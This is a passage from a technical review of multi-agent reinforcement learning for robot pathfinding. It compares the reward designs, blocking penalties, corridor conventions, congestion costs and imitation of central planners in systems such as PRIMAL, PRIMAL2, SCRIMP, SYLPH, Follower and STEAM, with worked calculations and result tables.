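The penalty stands in for a robot's effect on other robots' returns, which independent learners ignore, but its size is arbitrary. The waiting robot loses 0.5 per step, while the robot in its way loses 2, whether the detour is 11 steps or 50. Marginal-cost rewards, discussed later for cars, penalise the actual delay.

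### Predicting the penalty, and a reward that failed

The penalty depends on path calculations that the robot never observes, so the network has to infer from a 10 by 10 window when a penalty is likely. Sartoretti and colleagues therefore gave the network an extra output that predicts whether the robot is blocking another robot. They trained this output to match the result of the A\* test. The robot does not use the prediction to choose its actions. Learning to predict blocking presumably helps because the prediction and the policy share most of the network, so features useful for one, such as a narrow passage with a robot waiting in it, are available to the other.

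Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Path Finding with Prioritized Communication Learning*, kept the output that predicts blocking and added another that predicts whether the robot is on its goal. They report that blocking prediction worked better with the second output.

Before settling on the penalty, Sartoretti and colleagues briefly tried joint rewards for robots within the same field of view. They noticed no difference in behaviour and dropped the idea. The released code for PRIMAL's simulated world, *mapf_gym_cap.py*, still contains a reward of this kind, switched off by default. When it is on, each robot receives half of its own reward plus half of the average reward of the robots it can see.

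The corridor example suggests one reason why this may not have worked. Suppose, ignoring the final bonus, that the waiting robot reaches its goal in eight steps if the first robot makes way, and is otherwise stuck for good. If the stuck robot is the only one in view, staying lowers the first robot's joint reward by 0.25 per step, or about 5 in total after discounting, while making way lowers it by about 2.2. The joint reward therefore favours making way.

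If three more robots are also in view, all resting on their own goals, the stuck robot's losses count for only an eighth of the first robot's reward, because they are averaged with those of the other three. The first robot then loses about 1.25 by staying and about 1.4 by making way, so it does better by staying.

### Removing one fix at a time

PRIMAL combines the penalty with two other fixes. The robots imitate a central planner in about half of the training episodes, and they train mostly on small maps with many obstacles. Sartoretti and colleagues trained three versions, each missing one fix, and plotted mean episode length over about 314,000 episodes. All three versions ended up with longer episodes than the full system. The researchers conclude that all three fixes are necessary, because removing any one either made training unstable or led to a worse policy.

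This is evidence that the penalty helps, but no version used the penalty alone, so the curves don't show how much it would achieve without imitation. The paper reports no repeated runs, which makes it hard to tell how much of each gap is due to chance. The lengths also come from training episodes, so the version without the special choice of maps ran on a different mix of maps from the others.

Episode length is also an indirect measure of blocking, because an episode lasts the full 256 steps whether one robot is blocked from its goal or all eight get lost. A count of blocked robots would have tested the penalty more directly. The paper on SYLPH, a later system described below, reports such a count.

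### Results on new maps

Sartoretti and colleagues tested the trained policy, PRIMAL, with 4 to 1,024 robots on maps of up to 160 by 160 cells. On the largest map, with no obstacles, it succeeded almost every time, even with 1,024 robots. Central planners performed poorly there with more than about 100 robots because planning took too long. On a medium-sized map with few obstacles, PRIMAL succeeded more than 60% of the time with 512 robots, while the other planners did poorly.

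The ranking reversed on a small map with many obstacles, where PRIMAL began to struggle with more than 8 robots, while ODrM\*, the planner it had learned to imitate, could handle up to 64. Most of PRIMAL's robots still reached their goals quickly, but a few did not. Sartoretti and colleagues suggest handing these few over to a conventional planner.

The result with 1,024 robots is impressive as a test of scale, but it provides little evidence about selfishness. The robots filled only 4% of the cells, and on an open grid a single resting robot rarely adds more than two steps to another's path. Blocking matters on dense maps, where PRIMAL did badly.

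Li and colleagues later ran PRIMAL on 20 by 20 maps, with 100 random cases for each setting. The table shows the success rates.

| Share of cells with obstacles | 8 robots | 16 robots | 32 robots | 64 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93% | 92% | 92% | 75% |
| 10% | 90% | 88% | 72% | 7% |
| 20% | 48% | 50% | 9% | 0% |
| 30% | 15% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

ODrM\* solved every case with eight robots, so the maps were solvable. Neither paper breaks the failures down by cause. Some may have come from robots that got lost or met head-on, rather than from robots that stayed on their goals.

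### What the penalty misses

A hand-written penalty applies only to the situations that its test recognises. The whole test is in *mapf_gym_cap.py*, in the released code. The code applies a penalty of 1 for each blocked robot, while the paper gives a penalty of 2, so the code may not be exactly the version used for the published results.

If two robots are resting one behind the other in a corridor, removing either one leaves the corridor blocked by the other. The test finds no path before or after the removal, so neither robot is penalized, even though together they block all the other robots.

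Queues cause a similar problem. If five robots are lined up behind a resting robot, removing the resting robot opens a path only for the first in line, because each of the others still has a waiting robot in front of it. The resting robot is therefore penalised for blocking one robot when it is holding up five.

The penalty also applies only to a robot that stays on its goal. If the robot moves one cell along the corridor and waits there, it blocks the corridor just as much but loses only the ordinary 0.5 per step. No robots have been reported to learn this, but nothing in the reward prevents it. Delays of ten steps or fewer also do not trigger the blocking penalty, however many robots they affect.

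The code checks only robots within the resting robot's field of view, which extends about five cells in each direction. A robot that stops trying to get past and moves out of view therefore no longer counts as blocked. The loop over the other robots also ends one too early, apparently by mistake, so the last of the eight never counts as blocked.

Most of these gaps would be easy to close, but the robots' limited view is a harder problem. If the penalty includes robots that are out of sight, the network cannot predict it, but if the penalty leaves them out, it doesn't train the network to make way for them. A better test cannot solve this unless the robots also get more information.

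### Changing the reward for resting

*ALPHA* (2023), a system for maps with rooms and long corridors, extends the penalty to any robot that waits in a blocking position, and multiplies it by the number of robots blocked. It also penalises waiting and moving equally, whereas PRIMAL penalises waiting more, which discourages robots from waiting their turn at a doorway that fits only one.

Another option is to stop rewarding robots for resting on their goals. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), each robot receives 0.5 the first time it reaches its goal and another 1 when all robots are on their goals together. The penalty for a collision is 1, and ordinary steps carry no penalty. A robot that has received its 0.5 therefore loses nothing by moving away, and any chance of the team bonus makes moving worthwhile. This removes the 17%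 threshold from the corridor example without any test for blocking. However, only discounting and the time limit encourage the robots to finish quickly.

*SCRIMP* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) goes in the other direction, with no bonus for finishing and a blocking penalty of 1. Without the bonus, a robot in the corridor example now gains nothing by making way, however reliable the others are. It loses about 2.0 in reward by doing so, since the penalty for waiting is only 0.3 per step. A robot that stays blocked loses up to 6 (again with a discount factor of 0.95).

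Over many episodes, each robot will sometimes be resting and sometimes be stuck. Without the penalty, this would be a social dilemma, because all the robots would do better if everyone made way, but in any single case the resting robot would do better by staying. The penalty changes that, because blocking for eight steps reduces the resting robot's reward by about 6.7.

### Deciding who goes first

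SCRIMP's robots see only the cells directly around them but exchange messages with the whole team. When robots are about to collide, SCRIMP lets one make its move and has the others choose again, excluding the move that caused the conflict. PRIMAL instead stops them all and penalises them.

The choice of who moves is random but weighted. Robot $i$ gets priority with probability

$$P_i = \frac{\exp\left(\Delta_i + \mu\, d_i / \sum_k d_k\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\Delta_j + \mu\, d_j / \sum_k d_k\right)}$$

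Here $\Delta_i$ is a score based on how the team's total value estimate would change if robot $i$ went first, $d_i$ is the robot's distance from its goal, and $\mu$ sets the weight of distance. The sums are over the robots in the conflict.

The distance term is meant to keep robots from stopping where they block others. Suppose robot 1 has to cross robot 2's goal to reach its own. Robot 2 is closer to finishing, so the value estimates tend to favour letting it go first, which would bring a reward sooner. But once robot 2 is on its goal, robot 1 cannot get past. The distance term gives more weight to the robot with farther to go, so robot 1 is more likely to cross first. For example, with distances of 2 and 8, equal scores and $\mu = 1$, the more distant robot gets priority about 65% of the time.

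With 128 robots on 40 by 40 maps, SCRIMP solved all cases at obstacle densities of 0% and 15%, and 58% at 30%. ODrM\* solved only 20% of the cases at 30% density within its five-minute limit. In the cases SCRIMP failed, an average of about 14 robots were still off their goals at the point in the episode when the most robots were on theirs, so these failures involved more than a single robot being shut out.

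Wang and colleagues also tested simpler ways to settle conflicts. Stopping every robot in a conflict, as PRIMAL does, gave clearly lower success rates on the hard maps than SCRIMP's tie-breaking rule, and so did choosing the winner purely at random. They did not test a version without the blocking penalty, so the results support the rule but not the penalty. The rule also needs value estimates from the whole team, so SCRIMP's robots depend on communication in a way that PRIMAL's do not.

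### Counting a neighbour's best option

Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, replaced the blocking test with a more general reward. Each robot's reward includes the best result that its neighbours could still get on the same step, given what the robot itself has just done:

$$\tilde r_i = (1-\alpha)\, r_i + \frac{\alpha}{|N_i|} \sum_{j \in N_i} \max_{a_j} r_j(a_i, a_j)$$

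The neighbours $N_i$ are the robots at most two moves away, and $\alpha$ sets how much they count. Learning is more stable when the robot's reward uses a neighbour's best possible result instead of its actual reward, because the neighbour's mistakes then don't affect the robot's reward.

Song and colleagues added this reward to DHC, an existing system in which nearby robots exchange messages, and settled on $\alpha = 0.1675$. The success rate rose by more than 20% on the most crowded maps. With 64 robots on a 40 by 40 map, the average number of steps fell from 180 to 151.

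The improvement probably came from robots in motion, because the new reward gives a robot resting on its goal little reason to move. In Song and colleagues' system, a robot receives 0 for resting on its goal, −0.070 for a step towards it and −0.075 for any other step. If a robot stays on its goal in a corridor, its neighbour can get at best −0.075. If the robot leaves, the neighbour's best reward rises only to −0.070. The combined reward is about −0.013 for staying and −0.074 for leaving, so the robot still does much better on that step by staying. Song and colleagues prove that a version of their reward leads to the best joint behaviour, but the proof assumes that no robot has reached its goal yet.

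Looking only one step ahead is not enough for this problem, because the robot behind gains little from a single free cell. Most of the benefit comes many steps later, when that robot reaches its goal.

### Robots that choose how much others count

He, Duhan and colleagues (2024), in *Social Behavior as a Key to Learning-based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Dilemmas*, let each robot adjust the weight of another robot's reward as it goes along. Their system, SYLPH, borrows the idea of *social value orientation* from psychology, where an angle describes how much a person cares about others' results compared with their own. The robot's movement policy learns from the reward

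$$R_i^a = \cos Z \cdot R_i + \sin Z \cdot R_p$$

where $R_i$ is the robot's own reward and $R_p$ is that of one other robot, its partner. At $Z = 0°$ only the robot's own reward counts, and at 45° both count equally. A second policy chooses among five angles, and its reward is proportional to $R_i + R_p$. SYLPH also keeps a blocking penalty of 1 for each blocked robot.

To choose partners, the program finds each robot's shortest path, ignoring the other robots. If two paths pass through the same cell in different directions, the pair's conflict score goes up, and nearby cells count for more. Each robot's partner is the one with which it has the highest score, and it keeps that partner until their paths no longer conflict. Because an average over all neighbours mixes in robots that have nothing to do with the conflict, He and colleagues prefer a single partner. The failed joint reward in PRIMAL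 may have had this weakness.

The corridor example can be reworked without the blocking penalty, using a cost of 0.3 for every step away from the goal and again assuming that the stuck robot needs eight steps once the way is clear. For the resting robot, staying then has a cost of $6 \sin Z$, and making way has a cost of about $2.02\,(\cos Z + \sin Z)$. Making way has the lower cost once $Z$ exceeds about 27°. A large enough angle can therefore replace the penalty, and the incentive it creates depends on the length of the delay.

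A generous angle setting partly cancels the penalty for blocking. He and colleagues state that increasing the angle can never increase $R_i^a$, because all the rewards are zero or negative. But their proof divides by a negative number without reversing the inequality, and the claim is false for a robot that is blocking its partner. If the robot's own reward is −1 and its partner's is −0.3, $R_i^a$ is −1 at 0° but −0.92 at 45°, because the larger angle reduces the weight of the robot's own penalty. The error does not affect the experimental results.

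In one experiment, two robots started at opposite ends of a narrow corridor, and each had to reach the other's starting point. In 80% of cases the corridor had two recesses where a robot could pull in, and in the rest the map was I-shaped. SYLPH's robots reached both goals, while a modified version of PRIMAL reached an average of about 1.7. According to He and colleagues, PRIMAL reached both goals on every map with recesses and one on every I-shaped map. That would average 1.8, so PRIMAL must have done slightly worse than they suggest.

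They also counted how often robots blocked each other in episodes with eight robots. Each row of the table adds one component to those in the row above.

| Version | Random maps | Maps with rooms | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified PRIMAL | 6.9 | 3.1 | 27.2 |
| With a new memory component | 2.8 | 2.1 | 14.5 |
| With social behaviour | 0.56 | 0.41 | 1.7 |
| With tie-breaking by angle | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.52 |

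All four versions seem to have used the same blocking penalty. If so, the penalty alone left a lot of blocking in mazes, and better memory removed almost half of it without any change in the rewards. That part of the problem apparently came from the network's limited ability to infer its surroundings rather than from a conflict of interest.

The step from 14.5 to 1.7 is the largest relative improvement, but "social behaviour" combines several changes. Besides sharing a reward, the robots receive each other's angles, and the program chooses partners using everyone's positions and goals. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the shared reward from that of the extra information.

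Another test replaced the learned angles with random ones. When the angles changed on every step, the robots failed to learn a useful policy. When each robot kept one random angle for a whole episode, training with eight robots on random maps and maps with rooms went almost as well as with learned angles. On these maps, it may be enough that the robots differ, so that one gives way to the other. Learned angles were clearly better in mazes, where it also seems to matter which robot gives way and when.

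SYLPH outperformed SCRIMP across the larger tests, but neither came close to LNS2, one of the best central planners. With 200 robots on a random map, SYLPH took about 101 seconds on average and LNS2 took 1.6, although LNS2 was written in a faster programming language. He et al. also report that the trained robots still fail on some maps with rooms and some mazes.

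## Warehouse robots in narrow corridors and heavy traffic

In lifelong pathfinding, a robot gets a new goal as soon as it reaches the old one, so it has no reason to park permanently as PRIMAL's robots did. *PRIMAL2* (Damani, Luo and colleagues, 2020) trained a successor to PRIMAL for this task, on maps with long corridors one robot wide.

Each robot loses 0.3 for every time step it spends away from its goal, gains 5 when it reaches the goal and loses 2 in a collision. The reward is purely individual, with no penalty for blocking other robots and no team bonus. A robot that stayed put after a delivery would lose 0.3 per step, because it already has its next goal. Damani and colleagues also trained a one-shot version in which robots disappear when they reach their goals, so they can't stay there either.

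The robots still learned to act selfishly when they trained without further aids. They took their shortest paths and ignored each other, even though coordinating could have given them better paths and a higher total reward. In a corridor, this means driving in while another robot is coming the other way.

A rough calculation shows that this usually hurts the robot that drives in as well. With PRIMAL2's discount factor of 0.95, and counting only the current goal, reaching the goal on step $n$ is worth

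$$-0.3\sum_{k=0}^{n-2} 0.95^k + 5\times 0.95^{\,n-1} = 11\times 0.95^{\,n-1} - 6$$

Suppose a robot's goal is 12 steps away through a corridor, and another robot in the corridor needs six more steps to leave it. Driving straight through would be worth 0.26 if the other robot weren't there. Waiting six steps first is worth −1.40, and getting stuck for good is worth −6. Driving in is therefore better than waiting only if the other robot is more than about 74% likely to back out at once.

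So the individual reward already favours waiting, unless the other robot is very likely to give way. Robots still enter the corridor mostly because the resulting loss of reward comes many steps after the decision, which makes it hard to learn from, and because they may not be able to see the other robot when they decide.

### Two rules for corridors

Damani and colleagues defined two conventions for the robots to learn. A robot should never enter a corridor while another robot inside is moving towards it, and a robot inside a corridor should not turn back unless it is in a deadlock. The second rule supports the first, because a robot no longer benefits from driving in against an oncoming robot that will almost never back out. The second rule also makes it possible to tell from a robot's direction which end of the corridor it will come out of.

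At each training step, the program lists which of the five actions are valid. Moves into walls or other robots are invalid, and so are moves that break the conventions. The robots may choose only valid actions, and an extra loss trains the network to give the invalid ones a low probability. In its usual form, such a loss is

$$L_{\text{valid}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\Bigl[v_i(t)\log \tilde\pi_i(t) + \bigl(1-v_i(t)\bigr)\log\bigl(1-\tilde\pi_i(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

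where $v_i(t)$ is 1 if action $i$ is valid at step $t$ and 0 if not, and $\tilde\pi_i(t)$ is the network's output for that action, converted to a number between 0 and 1. This is supervised learning, because the program supplies the right answer.

Damani and colleagues found that the supervised loss worked better than penalties for breaking the rules. Whether a move is valid depends only on the current situation, so estimates of future return don't help the robot learn which moves are valid, and they can slow learning or lead to a worse policy. A penalty also gives feedback only on the action the robot tried, while the loss corrects all five actions at every step. By the end of training, more than 99.5% of the robots' chosen actions were valid.

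A robot can follow the rules only if it can tell when they apply. Each robot in PRIMAL2 sees an area of 11 by 11 cells, five in each direction, but the typical corridor length in training went up to 21 cells. Damani and colleagues therefore gave each robot three small maps describing any corridor entrance within two cells of it. Two give the horizontal and vertical distance between the corridor's ends, with zeros for a dead end. The third has a 1 at the entrance if any robot inside the corridor is heading towards that entrance, even one too far away to see.

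Each robot also receives a forecast of where its visible neighbours will be over the next three steps. The forecast assumes that each neighbour follows its shortest path as if it were alone, so it is often wrong in traffic.

### What the conventions achieved

To measure the effect of the conventions, Damani and colleagues trained one version without them and another without either the conventions or the corridor maps. With up to 64 robots, both versions had nearly the same throughput as the full system. With 128 or more, the full system's throughput was about 10% higher than that of the other two. Damani and colleagues suggest that in small teams, the loss of freedom to move cancels out the benefit of the conventions.

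The gain is modest, but the versions without conventions were not purely selfish, because they imitated a central planner in about half of their episodes and trained on many different maps (both discussed in later sections). No version used the conventions without the corridor maps, so the results don't show whether the conventions would work without them.

The strongest competitor was a *windowed planner*, a central planner that prevents collisions only for the next few steps (five here) and then plans again. It had up to 60 seconds for each round of planning. The table gives average throughput, in goals per step, on two kinds of public test map. A dash means every run timed out.

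| Map and number of robots | PRIMAL | PRIMAL2 | Windowed planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, 4–64 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Maze, 128–512 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Maze, 1,024–2,048 | 0.71 | 1.05 | – |
| Warehouse, 4–64 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Warehouse, 128–512 | 0.74 | 1.49 | 1.95 |
| Warehouse, 1,024–2,048 | 2.10 | 3.36 | – |

With moderately sized teams, the windowed planner made nearly twice as many deliveries as PRIMAL2 in the mazes and about 30% more in the warehouse. PRIMAL2's advantage is speed, since its robots generally choose their moves in less than a second. It was better only for teams so large that the planner could not finish planning in time.

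Crowding also reduced PRIMAL2's throughput per robot in the mazes. The largest teams had about five times as many robots on average as the moderate ones, but throughput less than doubled, so the extra robots delivered less or slowed the others down.

### From coordination to jams

*Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yamaguchi, 2025) studied how learning breaks down as maps get larger and more crowded. The maps were open squares with sides of 8, 16, 24 or 32 cells, and robots filled between 3% and 50% of the cells. Yamaguchi tested 19 combinations of size and density, with 2 to 288 robots, and did 50 training runs of up to 1,500 episodes for each.

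All the robots headed for the same goal cell. Each received a penalty of 0.005 per step and a reward of 1 on arrival, after which it no longer affected the others. The robots learned from their own rewards by deep Q-learning, but they shared one network. Each robot's input included an identification number, so the network could learn to treat the robots differently.

Yamaguchi placed each combination on two scales. One is the share of test episodes in which every robot arrived. The other is a stability index, $S = 1 - v/v_{\max}$, where $v$ is the variance of the errors in the value estimates during training and $v_{\max}$ is the highest variance in any of the combinations. Three phases emerged:

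- *Coordinated.* On small maps with few robots, both measures were high. With 16 robots on a 16 by 16 map, the robots soon learned to arrive at about the same time, and the share that arrived rose smoothly.
- *Fragile.* With 18 robots on a 24 by 24 map, coordination repeatedly formed and collapsed during training.
- *Jammed.* With 144 robots on the same map, few robots arrived, their arrival times stayed far apart, and coordination did not recover.

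Yamaguchi attributes the fragile phase to the moving environment described in the first section, which changes too much in this phase for coordination to last. Whether the phase occurs depends on the combination of map size and density, and the 24 by 24 map was already fragile at the lowest density tested. In the jammed phase, the environment changes less, but the network's updates become too noisy for learning to progress.

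The main evidence for this explanation is a test on the two smaller maps that left out the robots' identification numbers. The value errors varied little and the success rate stayed flat at every density, so all three phases disappeared. Yamaguchi concludes that small differences between robots make the environment drift. But robots with identical policies still change each other's environment when their shared policy changes. Another explanation is that identical robots cannot take turns, because they respond to the same situation in the same way. SYLPH's results with random angles that stayed fixed for an episode also suggest this.

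The boundaries between the phases are also less sharp than the word "phase" suggests. Yamaguchi drew them relative to the 60th percentile of each measure, so they depend on which combinations were tested. The success measure also gets harder to satisfy as teams grow. If each robot had a 95% chance of arriving, independently of the others, all would arrive in 90% of episodes with 2 robots but in only 19% with 32. Some of the decline on larger maps would therefore appear even without jams. Because all the robots share one goal, the experiment is closer to a crowd at a door than to a warehouse, where goals are spread out.

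### Making busy cells expensive

Too many robots can still head for the same corridor even when a rule decides who may enter it. *Learn to Follow* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by changing how robots choose their routes. In its system, Follower, each robot knows the whole map but sees other robots only within an 11 by 11 window, and the robots do not communicate. Each robot plans its own route with A\*, and a learned policy then moves it along the route and around other robots.

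An ordinary shortest-path search counts every cell as 1. Follower's search instead uses the cost

$$\text{cost}(c,t) = \frac{\max_{c'} \bar d(c')}{\bar d(c)} + n(c,t)$$

Here $\bar d(c)$ is the average distance from cell $c$ to all other cells a robot can reach from it. Central cells have a low average distance and lie on many shortest paths, so they get a higher penalty. The second term, $n(c,t)$, counts the steps since this robot's last delivery on which it has seen another robot in cell $c$.

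For example, suppose a corridor cell has a fixed cost of 1.5 and the robot has seen other robots there on four steps. The cell's cost rises to 5.5, so a route through six such cells costs 33. The robot will therefore prefer a detour of up to 27 quiet cells at 1.2 each, which costs 32.4.

The costs affect only the planned route, not the reward. The policy receives a reward of 0.01 each time the robot reaches the next point on its route, and the robot plans a new route if it strays. Letting another robot pass can still increase a robot's reward, because a robot stuck in a deadlock reaches no further points on its route.

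These costs steer a robot away from places where others have been, which mostly saves the robot itself from waiting. They do not measure the delay it causes to others. The group still benefits because the robots spread out, so there is little conflict of interest. But a robot can only avoid traffic it has seen, and it has no information about a queue outside its window until it gets there.

With 256 robots on mazes of the kind PRIMAL2 had trained on, PRIMAL2 delivered only about half as much as Follower. On a warehouse map, a windowed planner clearly beat Follower with up to 128 robots, but Follower did better with 160 and 192 robots when the planner had one second per round.

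Skrynnik and colleagues also removed Follower's parts one at a time. Throughput fell when they removed either kind of cost. In runs of up to 10,000 steps, the version that did not count sightings ended up with very low throughput, because jams kept growing once they formed. A version that kept the costs but replaced the learned policy with plain replanning had the same problem. So the robots needed both routes that avoid crowds and a policy for getting past each other.

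Traffic that all flows the same way is much less of a problem than traffic that crosses, but Follower's costs treat the two alike. Kato, Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Congestion Mitigation Path Planning for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Navigation in Dense Environments*, proposed a cost that distinguishes them, for a central planner that involves no learning. If $f_e$ robots enter a place by link $e$, the cost of that place is

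$$C = \prod_e (f_e + 1) - 1$$

The planner assigns a penalty of 20 to twenty robots that all enter from one side, and a penalty of $6^4 - 1 = 1{,}295$ to twenty spread evenly over four sides. It routes each robot by how much that robot would add to the total penalty. If twenty robots already enter from one side, another from that side adds 1, and one from a different side adds 21. Each robot is therefore penalised for the trouble it causes others, although the formula is a rule of thumb and not a measured delay. In a simulated warehouse with 1,500 robots, these routes raised the throughput of a simple rule-based method by up to 58%.

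### Correcting a trained policy

*STEAM* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds information about congestion to already trained policies. Every five steps, it works out each robot's shortest path and looks for pairs of robots that would be in the same cell at the same time. It then tests whether either robot could go around that cell.

If a detour exists, the program gives the cell a higher weight when calculating distances for the robot with the shorter detour. This changes the map of distances to the goal that the policy receives as input, so the policy itself steers the robot around the crowded cell.

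If neither robot can avoid the cell, one of them has to wait. The program picks the smallest group of robots that includes at least one from every such pair, and makes them less likely to move towards the bottleneck. It does this by lowering the network's score for any such move by about

$$\lambda = \frac{4}{h} + \frac{4}{d}$$

where $h$ is the number of steps until the predicted conflict and $d$ is the distance to it. If both are 2, the score drops by 4, which makes the move about 55 times less likely relative to waiting. If both are 10, the move becomes only about 2.2 times less likely. A last correction lowers the score for moves into cells that several neighbours would also like to enter.

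Feng and colleagues tested this with PRIMAL2's network on one-shot tasks, running 128 episodes per setting. The table shows how often all the robots reached their goals.

| Map | Robots | PRIMAL2 | PRIMAL2 with STEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense maze | 64 | 98% | 100% |
| Dense maze | 128 | 53% | 75% |
| Dense maze | 160 | 19% | 34% |
| Warehouse | 160 | 100% | 100% |
| Warehouse | 192 | 86% | 99% |

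Since the network's weights did not change, missing information about traffic must have caused a good share of PRIMAL2's failures. STEAM gets that information from a program that has every robot's position and goal, so the robots no longer act on local observations alone. STEAM also did not prevent most failures in the densest maze.

In the warehouse with 192 robots, PRIMAL2's total reward fell from 561 to 473 with STEAM, even though more episodes succeeded. Feng and colleagues explain that the reward penalises waiting, and that STEAM sometimes makes robots wait to prevent a jam. If so, the reward discourages useful behaviour, but the drop is weak evidence that the robots gave anything up, because the researchers must have calculated the reward differently from PRIMAL2's published method. Their figures for the smallest maze test come to 7.7 per robot, while PRIMAL2's published rewards give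 at most 5 for a single goal.

### One policy for the whole fleet

Choe (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields*, changed both the reward and the information. A single central policy controls all the robots, and its reward at each step is the total number of goals reached. It chooses their moves as follows:

1. A small neural network reads the whole map, including every robot's position and goal. For each cell, it produces scores for waiting there and for moving in each of the four directions. These scores are the *shared spatial field*.
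2. For each robot, the program starts from route probabilities $P^0$ that favour short routes to its goal. It then adjusts them using the scores along the next four steps.
3. If several robots are likely to want the same cell, the program lowers the probability that each of them moves there.
4. Each robot takes its most probable action, and the simulator cancels any moves that still collide.

The adjustment in the second step makes the probability of a route $\xi$ proportional to

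$$P^0(\xi)\, e^{S(\xi)/\tau}$$

where $S(\xi)$ is the sum of the scores along the route and $\tau$ is a learned constant. If two routes are equally short but one scores lower by $2\tau$, it becomes about 7.4 times less likely. The network can therefore discourage robots from entering a corridor before any of them get there.

Choe trained one policy for warehouse-like maps and another for irregular ones, using small maps with at most 160 robots. Both policies then ran on much larger maps with 10,000 robots. The table compares their throughput with that of Follower and WPPL, a central planner that keeps improving its plan for the next few steps.

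| Method | Warehouse | Berlin street map | Random map, 20% obstacles | Time per step, warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared field | 42.31 | 32.99 | 47.52 | 8.4 ms |
| WPPL | 42.79 | 19.86 | 34.28 | 1,809 ms |
| Follower | 8.52 | 8.78 | 26.53 | 2,629 ms |

In the warehouse, robots using the shared field delivered almost five times as much as those using Follower. They nearly matched the planner in a small fraction of its time. Follower had trained with at most 256 robots and only a local view, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the team reward. Follower's robots could also divide the computation among themselves, which a central policy doesn't need to do.

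The policy also developed something like PRIMAL2's conventions without being programmed to. Choe compared it with a version that looked only one step ahead, in a smaller warehouse with 400 robots. With one step, robots often entered a passage from both ends and turned back when they met, and 12.3% of robots leaving a passage came out at the end where they had entered. With four steps, this fell to 7.1%, and traffic in one passage that Choe examined closely ran almost entirely one way. Throughput rose from 8.38 to 9.17. Choe suggests that the one-way traffic caused the improvement, but did not test this separately.

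The shared field has two weaknesses. Throughput drops abruptly on extremely crowded maps, partly because robots in large groups choose moves that the simulator then has to cancel. Some robots also complete no tasks. On the Berlin map, this happened to 0.63% of the robots, or about 63 out of 10,000, over 2,500 steps. Most of them kept moving but never reached their goals. The reward is total throughput, so it doesn't directly penalise this.

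### Backing away to clear an aisle

A planner can also let robots share a corridor by deciding which goes first. In *prioritised planning*, a central program plans one robot's path at a time, and each robot has to avoid the paths of those planned before it. This is fast, but a bad order can leave a robot with no path. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, trained a neural network to choose the order, with new plans every five steps.

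The network's reward is an average over all the robots. It falls with each robot's distance from its upcoming goals, and it includes a penalty of 1,000 for each robot whose plan is to wait for the next five steps and another 1,000 for each robot for which the planner found no path. Unlike PRIMAL's blocking penalty, the waiting penalty does not require the program to work out which robot is causing the delay.

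Learned priority orders raised throughput by an average of 25% over random ones, with the largest gain in heavy traffic. In a warehouse with narrow aisles and 120 robots, they raised deliveries per robot over 800 steps from 5.97 to 10.74 when the planner tried one order each time, and from 8.21 to 11.31 when it tried five and kept the best. But with 80 robots in the same warehouse, each robot averaged 18.4 deliveries with learned orders, compared with 20.8 with a planner that searches for priorities as it goes.

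Zheng and colleagues also tested how the network handles a jam. They ran this warehouse with 100 robots and random priority orders until traffic began to jam, then switched to the learned orders. Deliveries began to recover about 75 steps later. At that point, the network was giving high priority to robots deep inside the jam and low priority to those at its edge.

Many of the robots at the edge were blocking a narrow aisle that the robots behind them needed. They then backed away from their goals and let those robots through, after which they could turn round and continue. PRIMAL's robots failed to make way like this when they rested on their goals. Here, a robot backs up because the planner has already reserved the aisle for a robot with higher priority. It gives up no reward by doing so, because no robot has a reward of its own.

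## Copying a planner that sees the whole map

The jammed robots in Zheng and colleagues' warehouse backed away because a central planner had chosen their paths. Imitation learning aims to produce the same behaviour in robots that choose their own moves. During training, each robot's network learns to use the robot's own observations to reproduce its part of a central planner's joint plan. After training, the robots run without the planner.

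### Why examples can break a selfish habit

In the earlier corridor example, the parked robot has to take eight particular actions in a row to make way. A robot that picks among its five actions at random takes that sequence about once in 390,000 attempts. Ruling out impossible moves improves the odds, but they get worse again once the robot has learned to stay on its goal. Trial and error therefore almost never produces an example to learn from. A central planner searches for a plan that gets every robot to its goal, so it produces an example whenever its plan requires the parked robot to make way.

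*Behaviour cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains the network to give the expert's actions a high probability. Sartoretti and colleagues use the loss

$$L_{bc} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\log \pi_\psi(a^*_t \mid o_t)$$

where $a^*_t$ is the planner's action for the robot at step $t$, $o_t$ is what the robot observes, and $T$ is the length of the episode. If the network gives the planner's action a probability of 1%, that step adds about 4.6 to the sum. At 90%, it adds about 0.1. The largest corrections therefore go to actions that the network almost never chooses.

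Behaviour cloning trains the robot to copy the planner's action regardless of the robot's own return, whereas the policy gradient depends on that return and covers only actions the robot tried. The robot therefore learns to leave its goal even though doing so lowers its own reward by about 2.35. The planner has already accounted for the effect on other robots, which an independent learner ignores.

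A policy cloned from a good planner learns little about getting out of jams, because the planner seldom gets robots into them. After a few mistakes, the cloned policy can end up in situations unlike anything in its training data. The *DAgger* method deals with this by letting the learner act and then recording what action the expert, here the planner, would take in the situations that come up.

### Half imitation, half reinforcement

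PRIMAL's teacher is ODrM\*, a central planner that first plans each robot's path separately. It then follows these paths through time, and where robots collide, it searches over the joint moves of only the robots involved. Sartoretti and colleagues set ODrM\* to accept plans up to twice as long as the best one, which makes the search faster.

At the start of each training episode, a random draw with equal odds decides how the robots will learn:

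- In a reinforcement episode, they choose their own actions and learn from their rewards.
- In an imitation episode, ODrM\* plans the whole episode on the new map. The program records what each robot would observe and do along the way, and updates the shared network with the cloning loss.

The two kinds of update mostly agree, because the planner also sends robots to their goals quickly, lets them rest there and avoids collisions. The reinforcement episodes cover situations the planner would have avoided. Sartoretti and colleagues chose behaviour cloning over DAgger because it was simpler, and left open whether DAgger would have done better.

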